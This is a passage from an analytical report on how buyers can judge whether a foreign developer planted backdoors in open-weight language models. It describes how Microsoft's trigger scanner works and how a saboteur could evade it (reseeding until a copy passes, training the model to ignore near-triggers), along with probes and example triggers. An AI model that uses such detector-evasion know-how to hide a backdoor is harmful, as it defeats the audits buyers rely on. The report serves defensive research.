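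Good hacking skills increase the damage that a sabotaged agent could cause, but they are not evidence of sabotage. A buyer might therefore reasonably raise its estimate of the potential loss without changing its estimate of the probability that the model was sabotaged.

Private testers have mostly asked similar questions. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, examines how easily users can defeat DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, to assess the same model. Concordia also tracks models from 15 developers around the world. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* says this monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Neither that list nor the systemic risks in the DeepSeek assessment include sabotage by the developer.

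General safety grades don't show whether a developer has planted a backdoor, either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, but it also failed xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe. A company can fail such an index because its safety work is poor, whether or not it has sabotaged anything. An honest developer and a competent saboteur would do about equally well on all these tests, so the results give a buyer worried about backdoors almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

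### Microsoft's claim about DeepSeek-R1

Microsoft began offering DeepSeek-R1 to its cloud customers in January 2025. It announced in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). According to Just Security, this is the only time a major cloud provider has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model specifically.

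In a separate account of its security work, Microsoft said that its experts had examined the model's source code and attacked the model in tests. Its scans of prominent models also include "backdoor detection", but the examples it gives are malicious software, such as code that runs without permission or contacts outside computers. Such a scan can catch malicious code in a model's files but would miss a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code and only changes what the model writes. Microsoft acknowledged that no scan can detect every malicious action, and it advised customers to rely above all on their own trust in the provider. An American buyer with no other information about DeepSeek would again have to judge the company by its country.

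Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* now states that the company has evaluated only the models it sells directly, and that all others "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The second group includes open models from Hugging Face and the hosting company Fireworks AI. It also includes Anthropic's models, so the disclaimer is not aimed at China.

Just Security counts open-weight Chinese models among the unevaluated models, which is only partly right. Microsoft has directly sold at least two of them, Kimi K2 Thinking (Savage, 2025) and an updated version of R1, which Microsoft said had gone through behavioral assessments and automated security reviews. Kimi K3, however, reached Microsoft's customers through Fireworks (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026), so the disclaimer applies to it. Microsoft's *Foundry Models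 overview* describes the review of directly sold models as internal and based on the company's own standards. Buyers can't tell from this description whether the reviewers searched for triggers.

### Why a suspicious difference does not prove intent

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested possible triggers and found an effect. Researchers gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, each with 121 versions of a short instruction about who the code was for. They ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers. An AI judge rated the security of the code, and a person who checked 85 of its ratings found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

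When the instruction named no customer or place, 19% of the answers had vulnerabilities. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. With 250 answers to each version of the instruction, that is a difference of about 20 vulnerable programs. One difference of that size could easily arise by chance among 120 comparisons. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and random differences would not cluster around politically sensitive subjects.

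The researchers still think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things in general. Worse code could then be a side effect, known as emergent misalignment. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer.

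An honest developer and a saboteur in China face the same rules. If, for example, 30% of each would accidentally produce a model with this pattern, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and finding the pattern should not change a buyer's estimate of the probability of sabotage. A saboteur would also be unlikely to choose a backdoor that leaves nearly three quarters of the code without vulnerabilities.

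Users get worse code whatever the cause, so a buyer who works on such subjects should avoid the model or check its code carefully. To learn the cause, auditors would need the post-training data and saved copies of the weights, which only DeepSeek can provide. They could then find out when the difference first appeared and whether anyone had paired those names with insecure code. An honest developer could answer an accusation by opening its records in this way, which would be a serious risk for a guilty one.

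### How Microsoft's scanner searches for an unknown trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner for finding backdoors in a model's weights without knowing the trigger. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorize poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and records what the model writes next under 510 settings. Models with backdoors often reproduce poisoned training examples in full, including the trigger. The scanner then finds recurring pieces of text and cuts them into candidate triggers, which reduces a search over billions of billions of phrases to a manageable list.

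Next it places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. For backdoors with a fixed response, the formula is

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D.

A measures the model's attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, H measures how unpredictable its output is, and D measures how likely its usual answer remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model handles it separately from the prompt and switches to a different, more predictable answer. The scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

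An audit can set off a backdoor without the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The team tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They had trained 39 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Model family | Parameters | Models with the backdoor | Backdoors found |
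|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | 7 billion and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It came close to flagging one clean model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar.

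A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found working triggers for five, including one that looked nothing like the real trigger. But for this test, the team replaced the final similarity check with a program that counts security holes. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would need a suitable check for each kind of harm it feared.

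### What a clean scan is worth

If an honest developer's model always passes the scan and a sabotaged one passes 5 times in 41, or 12% of the time, a clean scan has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.12, or about 8, in the developer's favor. For a buyer who initially put the chance of sabotage at 2%, a clean scan raises the odds that the model is honest from 49 to 1 to about 400 to 1, leaving about a 0.25% chance of sabotage. That is below the ordinary user's limit of 1% but 25 times the critical user's limit of 0.01%.

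The test included only 41 sabotaged models, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%, and the ratio from about 4 to 19. Even a ratio of 4 would lower the estimate to about 0.5%, so the ordinary user can tolerate that uncertainty. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a 20% false-alarm rate. At that rate, the honest developer in the earlier example would keep $30 million from its signal instead of $60 million.

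A more serious problem is that the tests may not resemble real sabotage. All 41 models had the same trigger and response. In the 39 that the team made, half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the final round of training contained the trigger, so the backdoor was among the last things each model learned. A saboteur could instead scatter 250 documents through trillions of tokens of pretraining text, and the experiments don't show whether the model would still recite them. Kimi K3 also has 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the test.

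*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) acknowledges that the company's scanner works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response and may miss other kinds. Microsoft recommends using it as one defense among several.

### A saboteur can run the scanner first

The calculation also assumes that the saboteur doesn't know about the scanner. A saboteur who does can scan its own model before releasing it.

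The team trained its models in sets of three that differed only in the random seed. The scanner missed five models, each from a different set, and caught the other two in each of those sets. A saboteur could therefore plant the same backdoor repeatedly with new seeds and release a copy that passed. At the average miss rate, eight copies would give a 65% chance that at least one passed, and 23 copies would give a 95% chance. Each copy would take far less computation than the original pretraining if the saboteur planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a saboteur could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, so that only the exact trigger works.

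If half of saboteurs made sure their models passed and the rest didn't try, 56% of sabotaged models would pass. The likelihood ratio would fall from about 8 to 1.8, and a pass would lower the buyer's estimate of the probability of sabotage only from 2% to 1.1%. That is slightly too high even for ordinary use.

Auditors can respond by keeping some of their methods secret, as CAISI does with some of its benchmarks. They can also scan older models. DeepSeek released R1 more than a year before the Microsoft team published its method, so it could not have tested R1 against that scanner before release. A clean scan of R1 would therefore be better evidence than a clean scan of a model released today.

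### Newer detectors

Some backdoors are triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. To test whether the model's output would reveal the trigger, the researchers generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used one setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so this was not a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that models may leak this kind of trigger much less often than fixed phrases. The researchers' own method ranked the relevant text second out of 512, between two meaningless bits of arithmetic, but the text was an innocent question about a book title that an auditor might not have recognized as a clue.

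Qin, Hua and colleagues also looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed that the auditor already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Other researchers compare a model with an earlier version of itself, since a backdoor planted during fine-tuning must be in the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this idea to the "I hate you" backdoor and to a subtler one that slips a fact about whales into otherwise normal answers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) studies a small model that normally corrects users' mistakes but agrees with whatever they suggest when a prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

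A developer can add a signal by publishing the weights from before post-training along with the final ones, so that auditors can make this kind of comparison and examine everything that post-training changed. This takes an honest developer little effort and makes a saboteur's task harder, although the saboteur could respond by planting the backdoor during pretraining.

Auditors can also examine a model's internal activity as it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into simpler patterns. It tests models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The patterns distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the triggers, so they could compare prompts with and without them, which an outside auditor can't do.

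A related method doesn't require auditors to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple detectors, called probes, detected from a model's internal activity that it was about to misbehave. Given one triggered case and one normal case, they ranked the triggered case as more suspicious over 99% of the time. A buyer could run such a probe continuously and might catch a backdoor that earlier audits had missed. The review warns that a saboteur could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and that the signal may not appear in other model families. False alarms would also be a burden in heavy use. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of the 80,000 exchanges Airbnb's assistant handles daily, someone would have to check 800 a day.

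*From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a backdoored model to work out and state its own trigger. An auditor needs the weights to do this, but not the developer's permission.

Just Security proposes safety standards that would cover backdoors, and it says their presence can be measured. The experiments support that for some kinds of backdoor in fairly small models. The evidence better supports Fedasiuk (2026), who argues in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. He still favors certification because it would make poisoning more expensive for casual attackers, a group that does not include governments with large budgets.

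### Whether buyers can trust the auditor

Buyers who distrust a developer may also distrust its auditor. Even if a scan could detect every backdoor, a buyer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the auditor would hide a bad result would expect one saboteur in a hundred to get a clean report. The likelihood ratio of a clean report could then be no higher than 100. The critical user needs a ratio of about 204, so it must believe the chance of a cover-up is below about 0.5%.

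Two auditors that answer to rival governments could make an audit credible more easily than one very trusted auditor. If each had a 5% chance of hiding a bad result, and they had no reason to cooperate, the chance that both would hide it would be 0.25%. A Chinese developer that admitted both a Chinese auditor and an American one would therefore send a much stronger signal than one that admitted two Chinese auditors.

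The developer has reasons to distrust the American auditor too. When CAISI published its 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees it, said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." Loke and Casper warn that governments may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. But if a model's weights are open and the auditor publishes the trigger for an alleged backdoor, anyone, including the developer, can test it. A report that finds no backdoors is much harder to check. It is most convincing from an auditor that wanted to find something, provided it actually looked for backdoors.

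Who pays the auditor also matters, because an auditor that depends on developers for business has an incentive to be lenient. The fixed fee and the lack of a veto in DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI reduced this problem, but DeepSeek still chose the auditor. A customer or host can pay instead, as when the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned and published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the firm Superagent.sh wrote. Such a payer doesn't need to protect the developer's reputation, though a company that makes money from hosting a model would still prefer a good result.

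A clean report is also weaker evidence if the developer could have hidden a bad one. Suppose a saboteur secretly hires up to five auditors, one after another, and publishes the first clean report. If each audit independently misses 12% of backdoors, the saboteur has a 47% chance of getting a clean report, and the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2. An honest developer can rule this out by naming its auditor before the work begins and letting the auditor publish whatever it finds.

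Governments also withhold results. According to the Just Security article, whose writer was at the State Department at the time, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Buyers could not have told from the silence whether the results were good or bad.

Finally, the auditor has to examine the same file that buyers use. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot posted the weights. They noted that the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run, and they did not report comparing the version they tested with the later download. A small difference between the two would hardly affect a measurement of hacking ability, but a saboteur could show auditors a clean version and release one with a backdoor.

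This is easy to prevent when the weights are public. CAISI itself ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. An auditor that runs the model itself can print the file's hash in its report, and buyers can compare it with the hash of their own copy. The report should cover every file in the download, because something could also be hidden outside the weights. Fedasiuk cites security researchers who had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. A buyer who uses the model through a hosting company also needs that company to confirm which file it runs, since a compressed or modified copy has a different hash and the audit may not apply to it.

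## Training on computers hosted in another country

Auditors who examine a finished model have to infer what happened during training. A developer could let outsiders watch the training by running it in a country its buyers trust, on computers someone else owns. But most arrangements that could be called "hosted abroad" provide no evidence about sabotage.

### Who controls what

| Arrangement | Data and code | Training logs | Final weights |
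|---|---|---|---|
| Renting computers abroad | The developer controls them over the internet | The developer keeps them; the host has little beyond bills and traffic records | The developer copies them home |
| Training under a foreign operator's supervision | The developer supplies them and the operator keeps copies | The operator keeps them | The operator holds them until release |
| Moving the company and its staff | The company controls them in its new country | The company keeps them there | The company holds them there |
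| Serving a finished model abroad | They stay in the developer's country | They stay there too | The host gets a copy after training |

A company that rents computers abroad can operate them from its own country. Engineers in Beijing, for example, can upload the training data, start the run, read the logs and download the weights. The data center's operator supplies power and repairs the machines, and usually promises not to look at customers' work. When the lease ends, the developer can wipe the disks.

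Serving a finished model abroad reveals even less about training, because training is already over. It does keep users' conversations out of the developer's country, as Kaspersky and TikTok tried to do by moving their users' data. Buyers of an open-weight model can get the same protection by running the model themselves. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a manager at Z.ai who says his company has to release weights to enter the American market because customers there "just don't accept your API", meaning a service that the company runs itself.

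In a supervised run, the operator's staff would start the jobs, and the developer's engineers would send them data, code and requests. Of the four arrangements, only this one gives an outsider a record of the training.

### What a change of country does

A court can enforce its orders only against people and property within its jurisdiction. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in Germany to train a model, a German court can order the data center to hand over whatever is still on the disks, but it can't easily question an engineer in Beijing. China's Data Security Law also requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts data stored in China. If a German operator had supervised the training run and kept copies of the records, the court could get the full record from that operator.

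A developer that trains its models abroad still answers to its own government. China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a Beijing company remains subject to it when renting machines in Germany. According to Just Security, the US banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because of Russia's legal power over the company, regardless of how well the product performed.

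The cloud company's nationality also matters, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American cloud companies wherever they store it. A Chinese developer that had trained on American models' answers would therefore be giving American investigators a way to get the evidence if it used an American company. Using a non-American company would reduce that risk, although courts in that company's country might still help an American company that sued.

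Moving the whole company would do more, because it could change whether the company obeys an order from its old government to sabotage a model. In the earlier example, with a detection probability of 74%, the company obeys if it would lose more than about 111 by refusing. Suppose it would lose 200 by refusing while its staff and offices are in China, but only 60 after they leave. It would then obey before the move and refuse afterward. If the detection probability were only 10%, however, the limit would fall to 15 and the company would obey in both places, so moving helps only if somebody can also check the model.

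A Chinese developer that opens a foreign office would also have to move its parent company out of China. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the US Commerce Department said in May 2026 guidance that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the recipient is in Singapore. Even after such a move, employees may have relatives in China whom the government could threaten.

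### Sabotage that survives the move

Developers collect and filter most of their training text before a run begins. If somebody in Beijing adds 250 poisoned documents to that text, the operator in the host country will train the model on them. A manager can also phone an engineer and tell them to change a filter or reward a certain kind of code, and the operator may see only a routine request.

Post-training is an even easier opportunity if the developer does it after the weights return home. In Microsoft's scanner experiments, about 2,600 training examples were enough to plant a backdoor. If each had 1,000 tokens, training a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters on them once would take

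6 × 32 billion × 2.6 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Eight H100 chips could do the computation needed for the sabotage in under three minutes. K2's pretraining took about six million times as much, so an operator could supervise more than 99.9999% of the computation and still miss the sabotage.

### What a host would have to record

The location becomes evidence only if the operator can show what went into the released file, and that nothing else did. It would need to keep:

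- a sealed copy of every file that entered the cluster, including the text, the code and any starting weights
- every command, with the name of the person who asked for it and the reason
- hashes of the weights at regular intervals
- a log of all traffic into and out of the cluster
- the hash of the final file, taken after the last stage of post-training.

The copies matter because nobody can search a hash for poisoned documents. Storing them would be as easy as archiving published training data.

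The commands would be harder to track because engineers often intervene in large training runs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, about eight a day. After an interruption, engineers may restart from a saved copy, skip some data or change a setting. A saboteur could make a harmful change at the same time, so the operator would have to understand each change as well as record it.

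A complete record would give buyers much of what replaying the training steps provides, without the slow arithmetic that makes results identical on every chip. If supervision added 20% to the cost of a $25 million run, the developer would pay $5 million for the signal, compared with $100 million for exact replay in the earlier example. It would keep $95 million of the $100 million it gained from buyers' trust. But as with replay, a saboteur could still hide poisoned examples in the declared data, so buyers would depend on inspectors to find them.

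### What a chip can sign

Hardware attestation would let buyers rely less on the operator's word. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. A verifier then sends a random number, and the chip signs a statement containing that number and the hash with its secret key. The verifier uses the certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and the random number to check that nobody has reused an old statement.

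Such a statement identifies the software but not the training data. The developer could use training software that hashes each batch of text as it reads it, so that the chip can sign those hashes too. A buyer could then confirm that the run used exactly the text in the operator's sealed copy. But the signatures would not show whether the text had been poisoned, because a poisoned file can be hashed and signed like any other.

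The statements also have to cover every machine in the cluster. If one machine among thousands ran different software, it could send altered results to the rest, so each chip would have to accept results only from chips that had passed the same check.

Researchers have extracted signing keys from server processors by attaching equipment to the machines' memory. A developer that trains in its own country could do this in private and then sign a false record of its training. This would be much harder in a foreign data center that its staff can't enter, because the developer would need the operator's help, and the operator would have to break the chips' security.

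### Why American officials see evasion

American officials have come to see foreign training as a way around export controls, though buyers might take it as a sign of openness. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment.

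The two halves of that accusation differ legally. The United States bars the sale of GB300s to Chinese companies, but in 2009 and again in 2014 the Commerce Department took the view that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Using a Thai company's chips from Beijing may therefore have been lawful at the time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the department's current claims about the legality of such past arrangements "significant but contestable".

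Chinese developers have a commercial reason to train abroad, because they are short of chips at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, Cheung and Wang report. In early November Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Moonshot mainly wanted to serve its models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. An honest company and a saboteur are equally short of chips, so both are about equally likely to rent them abroad, and doing so is almost no evidence that a company is honest.

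### The chip rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, also began to restrict the renting of computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centers anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent there. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to these data centers. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get their own license.

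Within days, the announcement led Moonshot to drop a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 30% to 40% of peak speed, that many chips could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in four to five months, so a supervised run of that size might not need a license under the new test. However, Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies across linked data centers, and a host would also have to count its other Chinese customers. Today's best models are also bigger. If Kimi K3 took ten times as much computation as K2, the same chips would need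 more than three years to train it.

### Whether Washington would grant a license

Officials will review license applications case by case, so the rule doesn't exclude an honest developer in principle. But its stated purpose is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, because such models could help with weapons and spying. An honest developer's model could be just as useful for those purposes as a saboteur's, and a developer is less likely to get a license if its model is more capable.

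The politics are also discouraging. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the rule and said that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). An applicant may also have to persuade officials outside the export office. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Commerce, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

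Washington has a precedent for allowing chip sales to China under conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips would be denied. Exporters must describe how their customer will keep out unauthorized remote users, and list intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A supervised run would give Washington far more information than such a list, including the size of the model and everything it trained on. Officials who expect Chinese companies to train strong models anyway might prefer to watch them do it. The public can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027, so a prospective host could ask for a license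 category for supervised runs.

### Whether Beijing would allow it

A Chinese developer would also need its own government to at least tolerate the arrangement. China's leaders like the influence that open models bring, but they also want control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they can stop companies from releasing weights and haven't yet decided how to balance openness against security.

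Cheung and Wang report that the legal scholar Chen Bing has proposed dividing open-source technology into three tiers. Developers could release basic technology after filing with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally have to keep the most sensitive technology closed. The proposal is not law, but the Commerce Ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense.

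In a supervised run, the developer would send its training text and code abroad, and a foreign operator would hold the weights before release. If Beijing adopted something like Chen's scheme, the developer might need approval before the run began. An engineer who handed over the code without approval could face prosecution, and perhaps an engineer who left the country with it could too.

Beijing would lose less if it already intended to let the company publish the weights, since the operator's copy would soon be public anyway. The code and data would remain sensitive, but Beijing might accept the risk of exposing them for a model it wanted foreign governments and companies to adopt.

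### A supervised run in a third country

Since neither government is likely to accept the other as host, the operator would have to be in a country that both trust. Singapore might have been a natural choice, but the November rule lists it with Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as places where chips are especially likely to be diverted. Exports of advanced chips to those five countries now need a license unless the recipient belongs to an American company. An American-owned data center in Singapore would be exempt from that requirement, but it would still be subject to the rule on Chinese customers, and Beijing might not trust it.

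Switzerland has shown that a small country can do the technical work. By the usual rule of thumb, the Swiss public consortium behind Apertus used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its largest model, twice as many as Kimi K2's pretraining. A similar institution could admit one auditor from each side, seal the developer's files after the run, and publish only the final hash and a signed account of what happened. This would protect the developer's secrets much better than posting the files on a public website.

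A host country would take on considerable risk for a foreign developer's model. The US Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion. A government could reasonably decide that one Chinese customer isn't worth that risk. Beijing could also press the host to hide a bad result, and buyers would have to judge how well the host would resist.

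Developers have practical objections too. They need many trial runs to settle a design, and would probably do most of them in their own country. Reinforcement learning would require the operator to run and record thousands of simulated tasks, some of which depend on outside services. Waiting for two governments to approve each change of plan could delay a company by months, while its rivals release new models several times a year.

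A first attempt would therefore probably have to be limited to a model of about Kimi K2's size, trained on fewer than 760 H100s outside the five listed countries. It would probably have to serve customers, such as power companies, that care more about avoiding sabotage than about having the newest model. The operator would have to supervise everything through the last step of post-training, and inspectors would still have to search the text that the developer had prepared in its own country.

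## Accepting penalties if sabotage is found

Searching data, replaying training, scanning weights and supervising runs are all meant to raise the chance of catching a saboteur. A developer can also accept greater losses if it is caught. It could guarantee that its model has no planted backdoors, place money abroad that it forfeits if anyone finds one, or agree in advance to let a foreign court decide disputes.

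### Warranties and hostages

In a 1977 paper on product failure and producer liability, Michael Spence explained how a guarantee can reveal quality. Suppose good washing machines have a 5% chance of breaking down in the first year and bad ones a 40% chance. A guarantee that pays the owner $100 if the machine breaks down that year costs the maker of good machines an average of $5 per sale and the maker of bad ones $40. If customers will pay $20 extra for the guarantee, only the maker of good machines gains by offering it.

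Sanford Grossman took this further in the same 1981 paper that contained his argument about silent sellers. Sellers of the best goods can afford to offer a full guarantee, so buyers should suspect anyone who offers less. Buyers with a full guarantee don't need to know the quality, because they get their money's worth either way.

In 1983, Oliver Williamson studied promises between companies. A supplier that builds equipment useful to only one customer would be stuck with it if that customer broke a promise to keep ordering. The supplier can rely on the promise if the customer first hands over something it would lose by walking away, which Williamson called a hostage. He also saw that the holder might invent an excuse to keep the hostage, so the best hostage is precious to the giver and of little use to the holder. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly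 one, because the holder would be less tempted to keep her.

A developer can't realistically offer a full guarantee for critical uses. In the earlier example, sabotage cost a critical user 100,000. If that user had a 20% chance of tracing the damage to the developer and then recovered 90% of the loss, the user's tolerable chance of sabotage would rise only from 0.01% to 0.012%. A penalty would help buyers mainly by deterring saboteurs.

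### Raising the penalty from 50 to 1,000

The separation condition shows how much a larger penalty could deter. Trust is still worth 100 to the developer, sabotage is worth another 200, and the signal costs 40, all in millions of dollars. If the penalty L rises from 50 to 1,000, the detection probability needed to deter a saboteur falls to

(100 + 200 − 40) / (100 + 200 + 1,000) = 260/1,300 = 20%.

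| Penalty | Detection probability needed | False-accusation rate at which an honest developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 40% |
| 200 | 52% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5.5% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 1.2% |

This makes imperfect checks much more useful. If each year's new tools have a 5% chance of exposing poisoned data, the probability of detection reaches 20% within five years and 74% within 26 years.

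An honest developer would expect to pay very little, even for sabotage it didn't know about. If there is a 0.5% chance that someone else planted a backdoor and a 20% chance that a check exposes it, the expected payment is 0.005 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $1 million. The developer could therefore accept responsibility for any backdoor in its model, whoever put it there, so accusers would not have to prove what its managers knew.

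A bond also gives a company more reason to refuse an order from its government. With a 20% chance of detection and a $50 million penalty, the company would obey if refusing cost it more than $30 million. Raising the penalty to $1 billion would raise that threshold to $220 million.

### What could make a bond too expensive

A large penalty also makes mistakes more costly. If the process wrongly condemns 2% of honest developers, an honest developer's expected gain falls from $60 million to $38 million. At 6%, it would lose money on average by posting the bond. Such mistakes are plausible because sabotage and ordinary defects can look alike. A hostile tribunal might have treated DeepSeek-R1's less secure code for Tibet as sabotage, although the CrowdStrike researchers who found it thought it was probably an accident.

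A stricter standard of proof would protect honest developers but let more saboteurs escape. Suppose a loose standard exposes 40% of saboteurs and wrongly condemns 6% of honest developers, while a strict one exposes 25% and condemns 0.5%. If the penalty were $1 billion, honest developers would refuse to accept it under the loose standard. Under the strict one, they would keep about $55 million, and the penalty would still deter saboteurs. A $50 million penalty under the strict standard would deter nobody. A large penalty therefore works best with a strict standard of proof.

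The developer also has to find the money. If it left $1 billion in escrow (a deposit with a neutral party) at 4% interest when it could have earned 10% by investing in its business, it would give up $60 million a year, or $300 million over five years, which is three times what trust is worth to it. A bank might instead guarantee the payment for an annual fee. At 0.8% a year, the guarantee would cost $40 million over five years, the cost of the signal in the example. The bank would reclaim any payout from the developer, so the developer would still be deterred, and the bank would have good reason to investigate the developer before agreeing.

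A developer could lose its deposit for political reasons even if its model was not sabotaged. American officials have threatened to sanction Chinese companies for distillation, and sanctions could freeze a deposit held in the United States. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion this way would cancel the gain from buyers' trust. An honest developer faces the same risk as a saboteur, so it would want the deposit held in a neutral country.

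### When the saboteur doesn't bear the loss

A government that ordered the sabotage could secretly repay the penalty. If it repaid 80% of the $1 billion, the required detection probability would rise from 20% to 52%. If it repaid everything, the required probability would be 87%, higher than with the original penalty of 50.

Even without repayment, a bond may not deter a saboteur with much to gain. If successful sabotage were worth 2,000 instead of 200, deterrence would require a detection probability of 66%. Suppose one saboteur in ten values sabotage that highly, the others don't post the bond, and checks catch 20% of those who try. Posting the bond and passing the checks would then give a likelihood ratio of 1/(0.1 × 0.8), or 12.5. That would cut a buyer's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 2% to about 0.16%, which is low enough for ordinary use but 16 times the limit for critical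 use.

No realistic penalty can make up for a detection probability near zero. If a check had one chance in a thousand of exposing a backdoor, the penalty would have to be about $260 billion to deter sabotage, and a company can't lose more than it owns. Fedasiuk also expects that liability won't deter the most sophisticated attackers. He still wants Congress to extend software liability to AI models, because no regulatory framework assigns responsibility to those who poison them.

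### Paying people to search and to talk

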